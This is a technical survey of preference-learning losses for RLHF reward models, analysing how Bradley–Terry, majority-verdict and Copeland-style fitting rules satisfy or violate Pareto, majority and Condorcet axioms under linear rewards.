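# Preference-learning losses built to satisfy Pareto and majority axioms

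## The setting, the axioms and the failure to be repaired

Preference-based reward learning is the stage of language model training in which developers fit a reward model to people's choices between responses. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The reward model, a function fitted to many such choices, assigns a numerical score to any response to any prompt. Developers then adjust the language model to produce responses with high scores. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

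Annotators often disagree, but the fitted reward gives each response a single score. Fitting a reward is therefore like holding an election in which the annotators are voters and the responses are candidates. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, provides conditions, called axioms, for judging elections. One of the weakest requires that if every voter prefers one candidate to another, the result ranks the two the same way. Ordinary reward fitting satisfies this axiom when the reward can take any form, but can violate it when the reward must be a simple function of fixed features. Since 2024, researchers have designed fitting rules that restore this axiom or a related one about majorities. These rules differ in their assumptions, in how much computation and data they need, and in which other axioms they violate.

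### Fitting a reward to choices

Most reward fitting starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If responses a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b), the model puts the probability that an annotator picks a at 1/(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))). This probability is one half when the rewards are equal and about 88 per cent when r(a) is higher by 2. The developer chooses the reward function that makes the recorded picks most probable. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into minimising a sum with one term, ln(1 + e^(r(loser) − r(winner))), for each pick. A term is close to zero when the winner has a much higher reward, equals ln 2 (about 0.69) when the rewards are equal, and grows roughly in proportion to the gap once the loser has the higher reward.

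On this reading, all annotators perceive the same underlying quality and their disagreements are noise. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey work that drops this assumption. When annotators hold different values, the fit aggregates their views, and one can ask which voting rule it implements. They also warn that the next training step can amplify seemingly minor errors in the reward. An idealised version of that step multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high reward. When β is large, even a slightly higher reward for the wrong response shifts a lot of probability to it.

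### Linear rewards and feasible rankings

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) introduced the model that most of the later work uses. A candidate is a prompt together with one response, described by a d-dimensional feature vector x. A parameter vector θ gives each candidate the linear reward ⟨θ, x⟩, the inner product of θ and x. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and these rankings together form the profile. An aggregation rule takes the profile and returns a θ, whose rewards determine a ranking of the candidates.

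A linear reward ranks candidates by their projections onto a direction θ. The vectors θ that rank a above b lie on one side of the hyperplane perpendicular to x_a − x_b. A ranking of all the candidates therefore requires θ to lie on a particular side of each such hyperplane, and for many rankings no θ satisfies all these conditions. A feasible ranking is a strict ranking that some θ produces.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the smallest illustration, with three candidates on a line: a at 0, b at 1 and c at 2. θ is a single number, and the rewards are 0, θ and 2θ. A positive θ gives the order c, b, a, and a negative θ gives a, b, c. The other four possible orders place b first or last, which no linear reward can do because b lies between a and c. In general, at most m^O(d) of the m! rankings of m candidates in d dimensions are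 feasible, and this bound grows only polynomially in m when d is fixed.

Ge and colleagues assume that every voter's ranking is feasible, so each voter has a private θ. They also give the rule complete rankings, although real annotators compare only a few pairs each. This makes a negative result stronger, because a rule that fails with complete rankings does not fail for lack of data.

Developers sometimes build a linear reward model by removing the final layer of a pretrained language model, treating the remaining output as a fixed feature vector and training a linear function on top. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers often train the features as well, which makes the linear model a convenient special case. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) also use the linear model when the voters are written principles, such as helpfulness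 or harmlessness, each of which corresponds to a direction in the feature space. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that alignment is an instance of linear social choice whenever linear functions can represent people's utilities.

### Four axioms

Write w(a≻b) for the share of voters who rank a above b.

- Pareto optimality (PO): if w(a≻b) = 1, the output ranks a above b.
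- Pairwise majority consistency (PMC): a PMC ranking is one that places a above b exactly when w(a≻b) > 1/2, for every pair. If the profile has a PMC ranking and that ranking is feasible, the output is that ranking.
- Condorcet consistency: a Condorcet winner is a candidate a with w(a≻b) > 1/2 for every other candidate b. If the profile has one, the output ranks it first.
- Majority consistency: if more than half of the voters rank a first, the output ranks a first.

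PO is a minimal requirement, and every standard voting rule satisfies it when all rankings are available. With hundreds of annotators, full agreement on a pair may be rare. Halpern and colleagues still care about the axiom because a rule that violates it disregards the strongest consensus the data can contain. Hollender and Kraiczy find it more pressing when the voters are a few principles, because a violation then means that a response can be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive the higher reward.

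A rule can satisfy PMC without being Condorcet consistent. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with three voters and four candidates. With the letters changed, the voters' rankings are d, a, b, c; d, b, c, a; and c, a, b, d. Candidate d beats each rival by two votes to one. Among the rest, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so no ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. PMC therefore imposes no constraint on this profile, and a rule could rank d last without violating it. Condorcet consistency requires d to be first, as does majority consistency, since two of the three voters rank d first.

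An example from Ge and colleagues shows why the definition of PMC needs the word "feasible". Six candidates sit at the positive and negative unit vectors of three-dimensional space, and a seventh, a*, sits at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Each of three voters gives most weight to a different coordinate, and so ranks a different unit vector first and a* second. Candidate a* beats every other candidate by at least two votes to one, and the pairwise majorities form a complete ranking with a* on top. No linear reward can produce that ranking, because the reward of a* is (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/4, which is at most three quarters of the largest |θᵢ|, while one of the six unit vectors has a reward equal to the largest |θᵢ|. So no rule confined to linear rewards can be Condorcet consistent on every profile, even when every voter's own reward is linear. Majority consistency doesn't have this problem, because if more than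 half of the voters rank a first, any one of their rankings is a feasible ranking with a on top.

### The theorem on convex losses

The Bradley–Terry fit belongs to a wider family. Take any nonnegative loss function ℓ and choose θ to minimise

L(θ) = Σ n(a≻b) · ℓ(r(b) − r(a)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of distinct candidates and n(a≻b) counts the voters who rank a above b. With ℓ(x) = ln(1 + e^x) this is Bradley–Terry; the hinge and exponential losses of machine learning fit the same mould. All three are convex, meaning that their graphs never bend downwards. Developers like convexity because, with linear rewards, it rules out local minima in which an optimiser could get stuck.

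Ge and colleagues proved that if ℓ takes some value below ℓ(0), and is either convex and nondecreasing or strictly convex, then every rule that minimises L fails both PO and PMC on some profile of feasible rankings. The theorem still holds when no θ attains the minimum, in which case the rule returns a ranking whose parameter vectors bring L arbitrarily close to its infimum. The requirement that ℓ take a value below ℓ(0) excludes losses such as max(0, x), which already have their lowest value at zero. For those losses, θ = 0 is optimal and gives every candidate the same reward, so any ranking counts as an output.

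The proof uses six candidates in the plane. Three of them, a, b and c, lie well apart, and each has a near-copy, a′, b′ and c′, at a small distance set by a parameter ε > 0. A second parameter δ, between 0 and 1, tilts c′. A fraction p > 1/2 of the voters rank the candidates a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the rest rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a, so every voter ranks c′ above c.

| Candidate | Position | Reward under (1, 2/δ), a majority voter | Reward under (−1, 0), a minority voter | Reward under (0.27, 0), near the Bradley–Terry fit for p = 0.6 |
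|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 2 + 2/δ | −2 | 0.54 |
| a′ | (2 − ε, 1) | 2 + 2/δ − ε | −2 + ε | 0.54 − 0.27ε |
| b | (1, 1) | 1 + 2/δ | −1 | 0.27 |
| b′ | (1 − ε, 1) | 1 + 2/δ − ε | −1 + ε | 0.27 − 0.27ε |
| c′ | (−ε, δε) | ε | ε | −0.27ε |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The printed proof needs a small correction. Ge and colleagues give (1, 1) as the majority's vector, but under that vector the reward of c′ is −ε + δε, which is negative when δ < 1, so c′ ranks below c. Nasipuri and colleagues remark, without details, that the proof contains a wrong parameter value and can be fixed. The vector (1, 2/δ) fixes it, because c′ then has reward −ε + 2ε = ε, and for ε < 1 the other candidates are in the stated order. The rest of the argument still holds, since the loss depends on the rankings and not on the vectors behind them.

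If ε were zero, each copy would coincide with its original, and the total loss would be four times the loss on a, b and c plus a constant. On each of these three pairs the voters split p to 1 − p. With p = 0.6, Bradley–Terry matches the split on a pair exactly when the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The three gaps cannot all equal 0.41, because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two. Since the loss is convex, it is lowest when b's reward is halfway between those of a and c, with gaps of about 0.27, 0.27 and 0.54. Given where the three candidates lie, b's reward can be halfway only if the second coordinate of θ is zero.

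Only that coordinate could have raised c′ above c. Without it, c′ has reward −0.27ε and ranks below c, although every voter prefers c′ to c. By continuity, the best θ stays close to (0.27, 0) for small positive ε, so c′ still ranks below c and PO fails. PMC also fails, because the majority's ranking is feasible and the rule does not return it.

Hollender and Kraiczy need only four candidates rather than six, because they copy a single point. Three would be too few for Bradley–Terry with complete comparisons, because if three points do not lie on one line, linear rewards can produce any pattern of gaps between them, and every finite optimum satisfies PO.

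Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated the six-candidate instance with noisy labels, p = 0.6, ε = 0.01 and δ = 2. With δ above 1, the vector (1, 1) does induce the majority's ranking, so the slip does not affect Rawat's version. The linear Bradley–Terry fit violated both axioms more often as the number of comparisons per pair grew, and at 2,000 it violated them in all thirty runs. Sampling error would shrink with more data, so it does not explain this failure.

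To measure how often such reversals happen outside constructed instances, Nasipuri and colleagues used records from an experiment in machine-assisted deliberation, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They pooled 500 questions, giving 2,000 candidates, and used 768 features. The linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24 per cent of the unanimous pairs and 22.71 per cent of the other majority pairs that remained after the researchers broke any cycles. Some of these reversals may come from the features rather than the loss, because the participants' rankings were not guaranteed to be feasible.

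### Why a unanimous pair can lose

Hollender and Kraiczy explain why a pair on which all voters agree may not be the easiest to get right. Suppose first that there is only one voter, with a private vector v. Scaling v up widens every gap in the correct direction and drives every term of the Bradley–Terry loss towards zero. The fit can satisfy all comparisons at once, because nothing limits the length of θ.

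When voters disagree on a pair, the total loss contains one term that grows when the gap is large in one direction and another that grows when it is large in the opposite direction. Once the difference vectors of the disputed pairs span the feature space, a long θ produces a high loss whichever way it points. This acts like a cap on the length of θ, and Hollender and Kraiczy describe the capped length as a budget, since putting more weight on one direction leaves less for the others. Comparisons with long difference vectors and directions that recur in many comparisons change the loss most, so they largely determine where θ points. In the six-candidate instance, twelve of the fifteen pairs are disputed and far apart. The unanimous pair c′, c has a difference vector of length about ε, so ranking it wrongly adds only a comparably small amount to the loss.

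They isolate the mechanism in an example with a single voter, imposing the cap by hand. (The symbols ε and δ take on new meanings here.) The voter's vector is (ε, 1) with 0 < ε < 1, and the candidates are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ), where δ is much smaller than ε/(1 − ε). The voter's rewards are ε for a, 0 for b and δ(1 − ε) for c, so the voter ranks a, c, b. Now require θ = (θ₁, θ₂) to have length 1. The Bradley–Terry loss has three terms:

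- for a over b, ln(1 + e^(−θ₁));
- for a over c, ln(1 + e^(−(1+δ)θ₁ + δθ₂));
- for c over b, ln(1 + e^(δ(θ₁ − θ₂))).

As δ shrinks, the term for a over c approaches the term for a over b, and the term for c over b approaches ln 2 for every θ. The total approaches 2 ln(1 + e^(−θ₁)) + ln 2, which is smallest among vectors of length 1 at θ = (1, 0), so for small δ the best θ is close to (1, 0). The reward of c, δ(θ₂ − θ₁), is then negative, while the reward of b is 0, so the fit ranks b above c even though the only voter prefers c to b.

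For example, let ε = 1/2 and δ = 1/10. The voter's own direction, scaled to length 1, ranks all three pairs correctly, with a total loss of about 1.68. The minimiser is close to (0.998, 0.055) and ranks c and b in the wrong order, but its total loss is about 1.34. Getting the short comparison wrong adds about 0.07 to its term, while widening the two long gaps lowers the other two terms by about 0.40 in total.

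The example has a single voter, who satisfies every linearity assumption, so disagreement between voters cannot cause the failure. Disagreement matters in the original theorem because it produces the cap that this example imposes directly.

The cap does harm only because the candidates share parameters. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) studied the same kind of fitting with a free reward for every candidate, and a form of PO holds in that setting. Suppose that a does better than b, both head to head and against every other candidate, but the fit gives b the higher reward. Swapping the two rewards and leaving the others unchanged would make the recorded choices more probable, so the original fit was not optimal. With linear rewards, this swap is usually impossible because any change to θ also changes the other candidates' rewards.

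Halpern and colleagues reach the same conclusion by showing that minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss ranks candidates by Borda score, which is the share of voters who prefer a candidate to a rival, averaged over all rivals. They derive this by setting the derivative of the loss to zero, assuming that rewards are unconstrained and all pairs are compared equally often. If every voter prefers one candidate to another, the preferred candidate has the higher Borda score, so PO holds.

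PMC can fail even when rewards are unrestricted. Suppose three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. The majority ranking is a, b, c. Candidate a wins 60 per cent against each rival, an average of 60, while b wins 40 per cent against a and 100 per cent against c, an average of 70. Bradley–Terry with unrestricted rewards therefore puts b first. The Pareto failure thus comes from the restricted class of rewards, while the PMC failure comes from how the loss weighs votes.

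Enlarging the class of reward functions does not necessarily prevent failures of PO, which Hollender and Kraiczy construct for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks. The constructive proposals take four other approaches. Developers can change the labels, fitting the reward to the majority's verdict on each pair, which guarantees PMC but not PO. They can replace the convex loss with one that counts disagreements and ignores their size. They can impose the axioms as constraints, either by searching among feasible rankings, as the Copeland-style rule LCPO does, or by allowing each candidate a small correction to its linear reward. Or they can keep the loss and the linear reward and control which comparisons they collect, so that no direction dominates through longer or more frequent comparisons.

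## Training on majority verdicts instead of individual votes

The smallest change a developer can make to ordinary reward fitting is to change the labels. For each pair of candidates, count the votes, keep the winner and throw the count away. Ge and colleagues fit θ to these verdicts by minimising the majority loss,

L_maj(θ) = Σ 1[w(a≻b) > 1/2] · ℓ(r(b) − r(a)).

The sum again runs over all ordered pairs of distinct candidates, and the indicator 1[…] equals 1 if more than half of the voters prefer a to b, and 0 otherwise. A pair contributes one term whether the voters split 51 to 49 or all agree, and a tied pair contributes nothing.

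If ℓ is convex, L_maj is also convex in θ, because each term applies a convex function to a linear one. Existing training code therefore runs unchanged on the relabelled data, with one term per pair instead of one per vote. The method requires several votes on each pair, which ordinary preference datasets often lack.

### Why the majority loss satisfies PMC

The theorem covers any nondecreasing ℓ, convex or not, that takes some value below ℓ(0). Suppose the profile has a PMC ranking and some θ produces it. Shifting ℓ by a constant doesn't change the minimisers, so we can take its infimum to be zero. Wherever a majority prefers a to b, this θ gives a the higher reward, so r(b) − r(a) is negative. Multiplying θ by a large number preserves the ranking but makes all these differences far more negative, so every term of the loss falls towards zero. Vectors that produce the PMC ranking can therefore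 bring the total loss arbitrarily close to zero.

Any other feasible ranking places some b above some a although a majority prefers a to b. Every vector that produces such a ranking has r(b) − r(a) ≥ 0, so the term for that pair alone is at least ℓ(0), whatever the vector's length. This lower bound is ln 2, or about 0.69, for the logistic loss of the Bradley–Terry model, ln(1 + e^x), and 1 for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 + x). Since vectors that produce the majority ranking can bring the total loss below ℓ(0), a rule that minimises L_maj has to return that ranking.

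The same scaling does nothing for the ordinary loss, in which disagreement between voters acts as a cap on the length of θ.

A practical test comes free with the proof. If the logistic majority loss, summed over pairs, ever falls below ln 2, then θ agrees with the majority on every pair, because one mistake alone would cost at least that much. (Training code usually averages over pairs. With N pairs, the threshold for the average is ln 2 divided by N.)

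In the six-candidate instance, all fifteen majority verdicts follow the order a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. With δ = 1/2 and ε = 1/10, the majority's vector (1, 2/δ) is (1, 4). The logistic majority loss is about 10.4 at θ = 0 and 3.23 at (1, 4). It falls to 0.94 at ten times that vector, 0.38 at twenty times and 0.02 at fifty times. It drops below ln 2 at a factor of about 13.5, where nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the three pairs of a candidate and its copy, whose rewards differ by only 0.1 under (1, 4). Unlike the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, this fit ranks c′ above c.

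So PO holds here too. A unanimous preference is also a majority preference, so any rule that returns the majority ranking respects every unanimous pair. The majority loss can violate PO only on profiles where no feasible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair.

### How long θ has to be

In the proof, θ can grow without limit, but real training usually restricts its size. Weight decay penalizes θ in proportion to its squared length, and early stopping ends the run while θ is still short. Either can bring back the old failure.

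The one-voter example of Hollender and Kraiczy shows this. A single voter is a majority, so the loss in that example is a majority loss, and its best fit still reversed a preference when θ had to have length 1. Any larger group with the same majority verdicts would produce the same loss and the same mistake. If the developer instead allows every θ of length up to R, the mistake disappears at the value of R where the best vector has the form (t, t), which gives b and c equal rewards. The gradient of the loss must be parallel to that vector, so t = ln(1 + 2/δ). The fit is therefore correct once R exceeds √2 · ln(1 + 2/δ), which is about 4.3 for δ = 1/10.

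The six-candidate instance needs a much longer θ to rank c′ above c. With δ = 1/2 and ε = 1/10, the best θ of length at most R ranks c′ below c until R reaches about 18.3. Shrinking ε to 1/100 raises this threshold to about 176. Weight decay has the same effect as a length limit. If the developer adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the summed loss, then with ε = 1/10 any λ above roughly 0.0015 puts c′ back below c. The output then violates both axioms even though the labels unanimously favour c′ over c, the majority ranking is feasible, and the optimiser has found the exact minimum.

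What happens without weight decay depends on how the optimiser travels. To connect the question to known results, treat each majority verdict as a data point, the feature vector of the winner minus that of the loser. A θ that agrees with every verdict has a positive inner product with every data point. Statisticians call such data linearly separable, so the verdicts are separable exactly when the profile has a feasible PMC ranking (ties aside). Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does with the logistic loss on data of this kind. Provided that the step size is small enough, the loss goes to zero, the length of θ goes to infinity, and every data point ends up on the correct side. After t steps,

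θ(t) = ŵ · ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every winner a lead of at least 1 over its loser, and the remainder ρ(t) grows far more slowly than ln t (for almost all datasets it stays bounded). The direction of θ thus approaches the direction of ŵ, known as the maximum-margin direction. In the six-candidate instance that direction is (1, 2/δ), the majority vector used above.

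This helps with PMC, but convergence is slow. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while the gap between the direction of θ and ŵ shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t. Soudry and colleagues remark that the loss may have to become exponentially small before θ is close to the maximum-margin direction. PMC requires only that θ enter the cone of vectors that rank every pair correctly, but even this can take many steps when some pairs have very short difference vectors. The six-candidate example has only two parameters and fifteen comparisons. Suppose ε = 1/10 and gradient descent starts at zero with a step size of 0.25, close to the largest that the theorem permits. The first step follows the long difference vectors and puts c′ below c, and it takes roughly 2,500 steps to correct the order. With ε = 1/100, it takes about a hundred times as many.

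The benefit of larger steps depends on how the developer chooses them. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extended the analysis to constant step sizes beyond the classical limit and found the same 1/ln t rate. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, let the steps grow to compensate for the vanishing gradient and improved the rate to ln t/√t for linear models with exponential loss. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam may converge to a different direction, which would matter if the goal were the maximum-margin vector, but any optimiser that drives the summed loss below ln 2 is enough for PMC.

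With hinge loss, the vector doesn't have to grow without limit, because the loss terms reach exactly zero once each winner leads by 1. The shortest vector that achieves this is ŵ, which still has a length of about 41 in the six-candidate instance with ε = 1/10.

### Free rewards and the Copeland order

The results so far concern rewards that share a parameter vector. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied the logistic majority loss with a separate, unrestricted reward for every candidate and proved a much stronger theorem. If every voter supplies a complete ranking, the fit satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. They call the method Copeland RLHF because the rewards rank the candidates by Copeland score, the number of rivals a candidate beats by majority.

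The derivation takes only a few lines. Let P(k, j) = 1/(1 + e^(r(j) − r(k))) be the probability that the fitted model assigns to k beating j. If the majority prefers k to j, raising r(k) lowers that pair's term at the rate 1 − P(k, j). If the majority prefers j, raising r(k) increases the term at the rate P(k, j). Adding up over all rivals, the derivative of the loss with respect to r(k) is

Σ P(k, j) − (number of rivals that k beats).

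At an optimum the derivative is zero, so each candidate's predicted number of wins equals its actual number of wins. If candidate i has a higher reward than candidate k, the model gives i a better chance than k against every third candidate, and a chance above one half against k. So i has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins. Candidates with equal rewards likewise have equal Copeland scores.

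The same argument holds when the wins are fractions. If vote shares replace majority verdicts, the equations give the Borda order, which is also the order the ordinary loss gives when rewards are unconstrained.

The argument assumes that an optimum exists, but often none does. Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates a theorem that Ford proved in 1957: the Bradley–Terry model has a finite best fit, unique up to adding a constant to all rewards, exactly when one can follow arrows from any candidate to any other. Otherwise, as Butler and Whelan (2000) note in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, some estimated win probabilities go to 0 or 1.

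With one verdict per pair, the condition fails whenever the candidates split into two groups and every member of the first beats every member of the second. Raising the first group's rewards together always lowers the loss, so no finite rewards minimize it. A Condorcet winner forms such a first group by itself, and a PMC ranking can be split this way at any position. Xiao and colleagues' proof starts by setting the derivative to zero, so it leaves out the profiles to which PMC and Condorcet consistency apply.

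The theorem still holds, because the gap is easy to close. The candidates can be divided into as many successive groups as possible such that everyone in an earlier group beats everyone in a later one. As the fit approaches the optimum, the groups' scores move ever further apart, while the equation above still determines the order within each group. A member of an earlier group also has a higher Copeland score than any member of a later group, since it beats everyone in that later group and in every group after it. The limiting order is therefore the Copeland order.

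Weight decay is an even simpler fix. It adds (λ/2)Σ r(k)² to the loss, with any λ > 0, which guarantees a finite optimum. At that optimum, the actual wins of k equal its predicted wins plus λ · r(k). This sum rises with r(k), so the order is Copeland's for every λ. Early stopping also preserves the order. If the rewards start at zero, the first gradient step moves each one in proportion to the candidate's Copeland score minus the average score, so the order is correct immediately. Both results hold when the rewards are free parameters.

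The proof of PO also uses the fact that if every voter prefers y to z, then y beats every candidate that z beats by majority, since each voter who prefers z to that candidate also prefers y to it. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the score of z is never higher than that of y. It is strictly lower, because y also beats z.

Xiao and colleagues present their result as cleaner and more direct than LCPO, which Ge and colleagues built for linear rewards, but the two solve different problems. Giving every candidate its own free reward amounts to a table of scores, with no entry for a response that nobody has compared. Developers need a reward model to score the new responses that the language model will produce, and a model that can do this has to share parameters between candidates. Xiao and colleagues ran no experiments, so there is no measurement yet of how Copeland RLHF behaves in training.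 They name its need for additional labellers and data as the method's main limitation.

### A majority of one

Xiao and colleagues also use their theorem to explain why ordinary RLHF works as well as it does in practice, despite failing so many axioms. Their explanation assumes that exactly one labeller judges each pair of responses. Developers rarely pay for a second label on every pair because it would roughly double the cost of annotation. With one label per pair, every vote share is 0 or 1, so that label is the majority verdict and the ordinary loss is the same as the majority loss. Ordinary RLHF with free rewards then satisfies PMC and Condorcet consistency.

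They allow cyclic labels, even from one person, and therefore fail Pareto optimality (PO). If the only labeller prefers y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁, each response has one win, so the fit gives all three the same reward and does not reflect the unanimous preference for y₁ over y₂. Majority consistency also has no clear meaning here, because a labeller with cyclic preferences has no first choice.

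The claim is mathematically correct, but the majority that the fit respects is the one in the dataset. PMC is an attractive axiom when the voters are the people whose values the model should reflect. Under the one-label assumption, the dataset's majority on each pair is the one person who happened to receive that comparison.

Individual votes can differ greatly from majority verdicts, even in a small example. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes five people whose colour preferences follow the same pattern as the five-voter profile on which unrestricted Bradley–Terry rewards violated PMC. Three rank blue, red, green, and two rank red, green, blue, so the population's PMC ranking is blue, red, green. A dataset might contain just one label for each of the three pairs, each from a person drawn at random.

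| Labels on blue's two comparisons | Probability | Order after fitting free rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Blue beats red and green | 36% | Blue, red, green |
| Blue beats red, loses to green | 24% | All three equal |
| Blue loses to red, beats green | 24% | Red, blue, green |
| Blue loses to both | 16% | Red, green, blue |

In every row, the fit matches the majority in its dataset, as far as one exists. It returns the population's ranking 36 per cent of the time and puts red alone at the top 40 per cent of the time. If one randomly chosen person labels all three pairs, the chance of recovering the population's ranking rises to 60 per cent, because that is the share of people who hold it. OpenAI used something like this second design. Xiao and colleagues quote a description of an early RLHF pipeline there, in which a labeller ranked four to nine responses to one prompt. Reproducing that labeller's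 ranking satisfies PMC in the dataset, but it doesn't combine different people's preferences.

Adding more prompts doesn't fix this, and if the reward generalises across prompts, it makes the outcome more reliably wrong. Suppose there are thousands of prompts, each with a blue, a red and a green response and one label per pair, and the reward depends only on colour. Replacing votes with majority verdicts would change nothing, because no pair has more than one label. Across all the prompts, blue beats red in about 60% of their comparisons, blue beats green in about 60%, and red always beats green. Fitting the reward to these labels is the ordinary Bradley–Terry problem for the whole population, and its solution ranks red first, as in the earlier five-voter profile, although three people in five like blue best. The one-label theorem doesn't apply because responses to different prompts no longer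 have separate rewards.

Xiao and colleagues call the consistency of current practice "largely incidental", a by-product of limited budgets, and recommend taking majority votes once developers collect several labels per pair. That recommendation is sounder than the explanation of past success. A developer who wants to respect the majority of a population has to collect enough votes for each verdict to identify that majority, or pool votes across comparisons that deserve the same answer.

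### Why no majority-only rule satisfies Pareto optimality

Suppose from now on that the developer knows every majority verdict exactly and that rewards are linear again. PMC then constrains the fit only if the verdicts form a feasible ranking. The verdicts may instead contain a cycle. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with three labellers, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The verdicts may also form a ranking that no θ produces. In both cases, some terms of the majority loss conflict, much as the terms from disagreeing voters do in the ordinary loss, and PMC no longer guarantees PO.

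There was a good reason to look for a better function of the verdicts to fix this. If a majority-only rule, one that uses only which candidate wins each pair, satisfied PO, it would automatically satisfy PMC too. Take a profile with a feasible PMC ranking and a second profile in which every voter submits exactly that ranking. The verdicts are the same in both, so the rule must give the same output for both. PO forces the output for the second profile to be that ranking, so the rule must also output it for the first.

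Ge and colleagues proved that no such rule exists when the output has to come from a linear reward. Their construction uses nine candidates in four dimensions. In simplified notation, p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ sit at the four unit vectors, q₁, q₂, q₃ and q₄ sit at their negatives, and c* sits at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5). The majority verdicts are as follows:

- c* beats every other candidate;
- every p beats every q;
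- p₁ beats p₂ and p₃, p₂ beats p₃ and p₄, p₃ beats p₄, and p₄ beats p₁;
- among the q's, every verdict is the reverse of the one among the p's.

No linear reward can put c* first, for the same reason that none could put a* first in the seven-candidate example. So any ranking the rule produces from the verdicts places at least one candidate above c*.

The rest of the proof shows that whichever candidate this is, the same verdicts could have come from voters who all rank it below c*. Each profile has five voters, and each voter ranks one of the p's first, c* second, then the other three p's, and then the q's in the reverse of that voter's order of the p's. These rankings are feasible. For example, a voter with the order p₂, p₁, p₃, p₄ could have the vector (3η, 1, 2η, η) for a small η > 0, which gives c* a reward slightly above 1/5, lower than p₂'s but higher than every other candidate's.

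Since c* is always second, a candidate that no voter ranks first is unanimously worse than c*. For each of the p's there is a profile in which nobody ranks it first:

| Candidate that no voter ranks first | The five voters' orders of the p's, by index |
|---|---|
| p₁ | 2134, 3124, 3241, 4123, 4123 |
| p₂ | 1234, 1234, 3241, 3241, 4123 |
| p₃ | 1234, 1234, 2341, 2341, 4123 |
| p₄ | 1234, 1234, 2413, 2413, 3412 |

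All four profiles produce the verdicts listed above. For instance, p₄ comes before p₁ in exactly three of the five orders in every profile. The rule therefore receives the same input each time, and its output can't depend on the profile. If the output places p₁ above c*, it violates PO on the first profile. Placing p₂, p₃ or p₄ above c* violates PO on one of the other three. If the output places any of the q's above c*, it violates PO on all four profiles, because every voter ranks all the q's below c*.

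The best fit under the logistic majority loss has θ₁ = θ₂ > θ₃ = θ₄ > 0, so p₁ and p₂ tie for first place, above c*. The violation on the first profile is that p₁ gets a higher reward than c*, although all five voters prefer c* to p₁.

Ge and colleagues' construction has no PMC ranking, because p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ beat one another in a cycle and no ranking can agree with all four of those verdicts. Their remark that it has an infeasible one is therefore a slip. The theorem needs only a Condorcet winner that linear rewards cannot put on top, and the construction has one, c*.

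Without the linear restriction, Copeland's rule is majority-only and satisfies PO, by the argument given above for y and z. On these nine candidates it puts c* first with eight wins, which respects every voter's preference for c* in all four profiles. The linear restriction rules out putting c* first, so another candidate must go above it, and a good choice depends on the individual votes. In the first profile c* beats p₁ by five votes to none, while in the other three it beats p₁ by three to two. Placing p₁ above c* is unacceptable in the first profile but may be a reasonable compromise in the others. A majority verdict records both results as a win for c*, so to satisfy PO a linear rule must also use information about which preferences are unanimous, as LCPO does.

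## A Copeland rule restricted to feasible rankings

If every ranking were feasible, developers could use Copeland's rule, which needs only the majority verdicts and satisfies both PO and PMC. With linear rewards, however, the Copeland ranking is often infeasible. Ge and colleagues designed a rule called leximax Copeland subject to PO (LCPO), which follows the Copeland order as far as the features allow and never reverses a unanimous preference. LCPO builds a ranking from the top down, solving a linear program to check each placement, instead of minimising a loss.

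### How LCPO builds a ranking

A simpler version, leximax Copeland, ignores unanimity. It gives first place to the candidate with the highest Copeland score among those that some θ can rank first. It keeps that choice, gives second place to the highest-scoring candidate that can still come second, and continues in the same way down the ranking.

"Leximax" means that earlier positions take absolute priority, as earlier letters do in a dictionary. The rule compares two feasible rankings by listing their candidates' Copeland scores from top to bottom, and it selects the ranking with the higher score at the first position where the lists differ. The list 5, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 therefore beats 4, 5, 3, 2, 1, 0, although the second is much closer to descending order.

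Leximax Copeland is a majority-only rule, so with linear rewards it violates PO on some profiles. LCPO follows the same procedure but considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. Its inputs are the candidates' feature vectors, the majority's verdict on each pair and a list of the unanimous pairs. It works as follows:

1. Compute the Copeland scores and sort the candidates by score, breaking ties by some fixed order.
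2. Take the highest-scoring candidate without a position and test whether it can fill the next one.
3. If the test fails, try the next candidate in the order. If it succeeds, fix the candidate in that position.
4. Return to step 2 until every position is full, then output the θ that the last successful test found.

Each test looks for a θ such that

r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 for every required pair (a, b).

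Each placed candidate must rank above the next one, the last placed candidate above the one under test, and the one under test above all the remaining candidates. The ranking must also respect every unanimous pair. Because r is linear in θ, these conditions are linear inequalities, and a linear program either finds a solution or shows that none exists.

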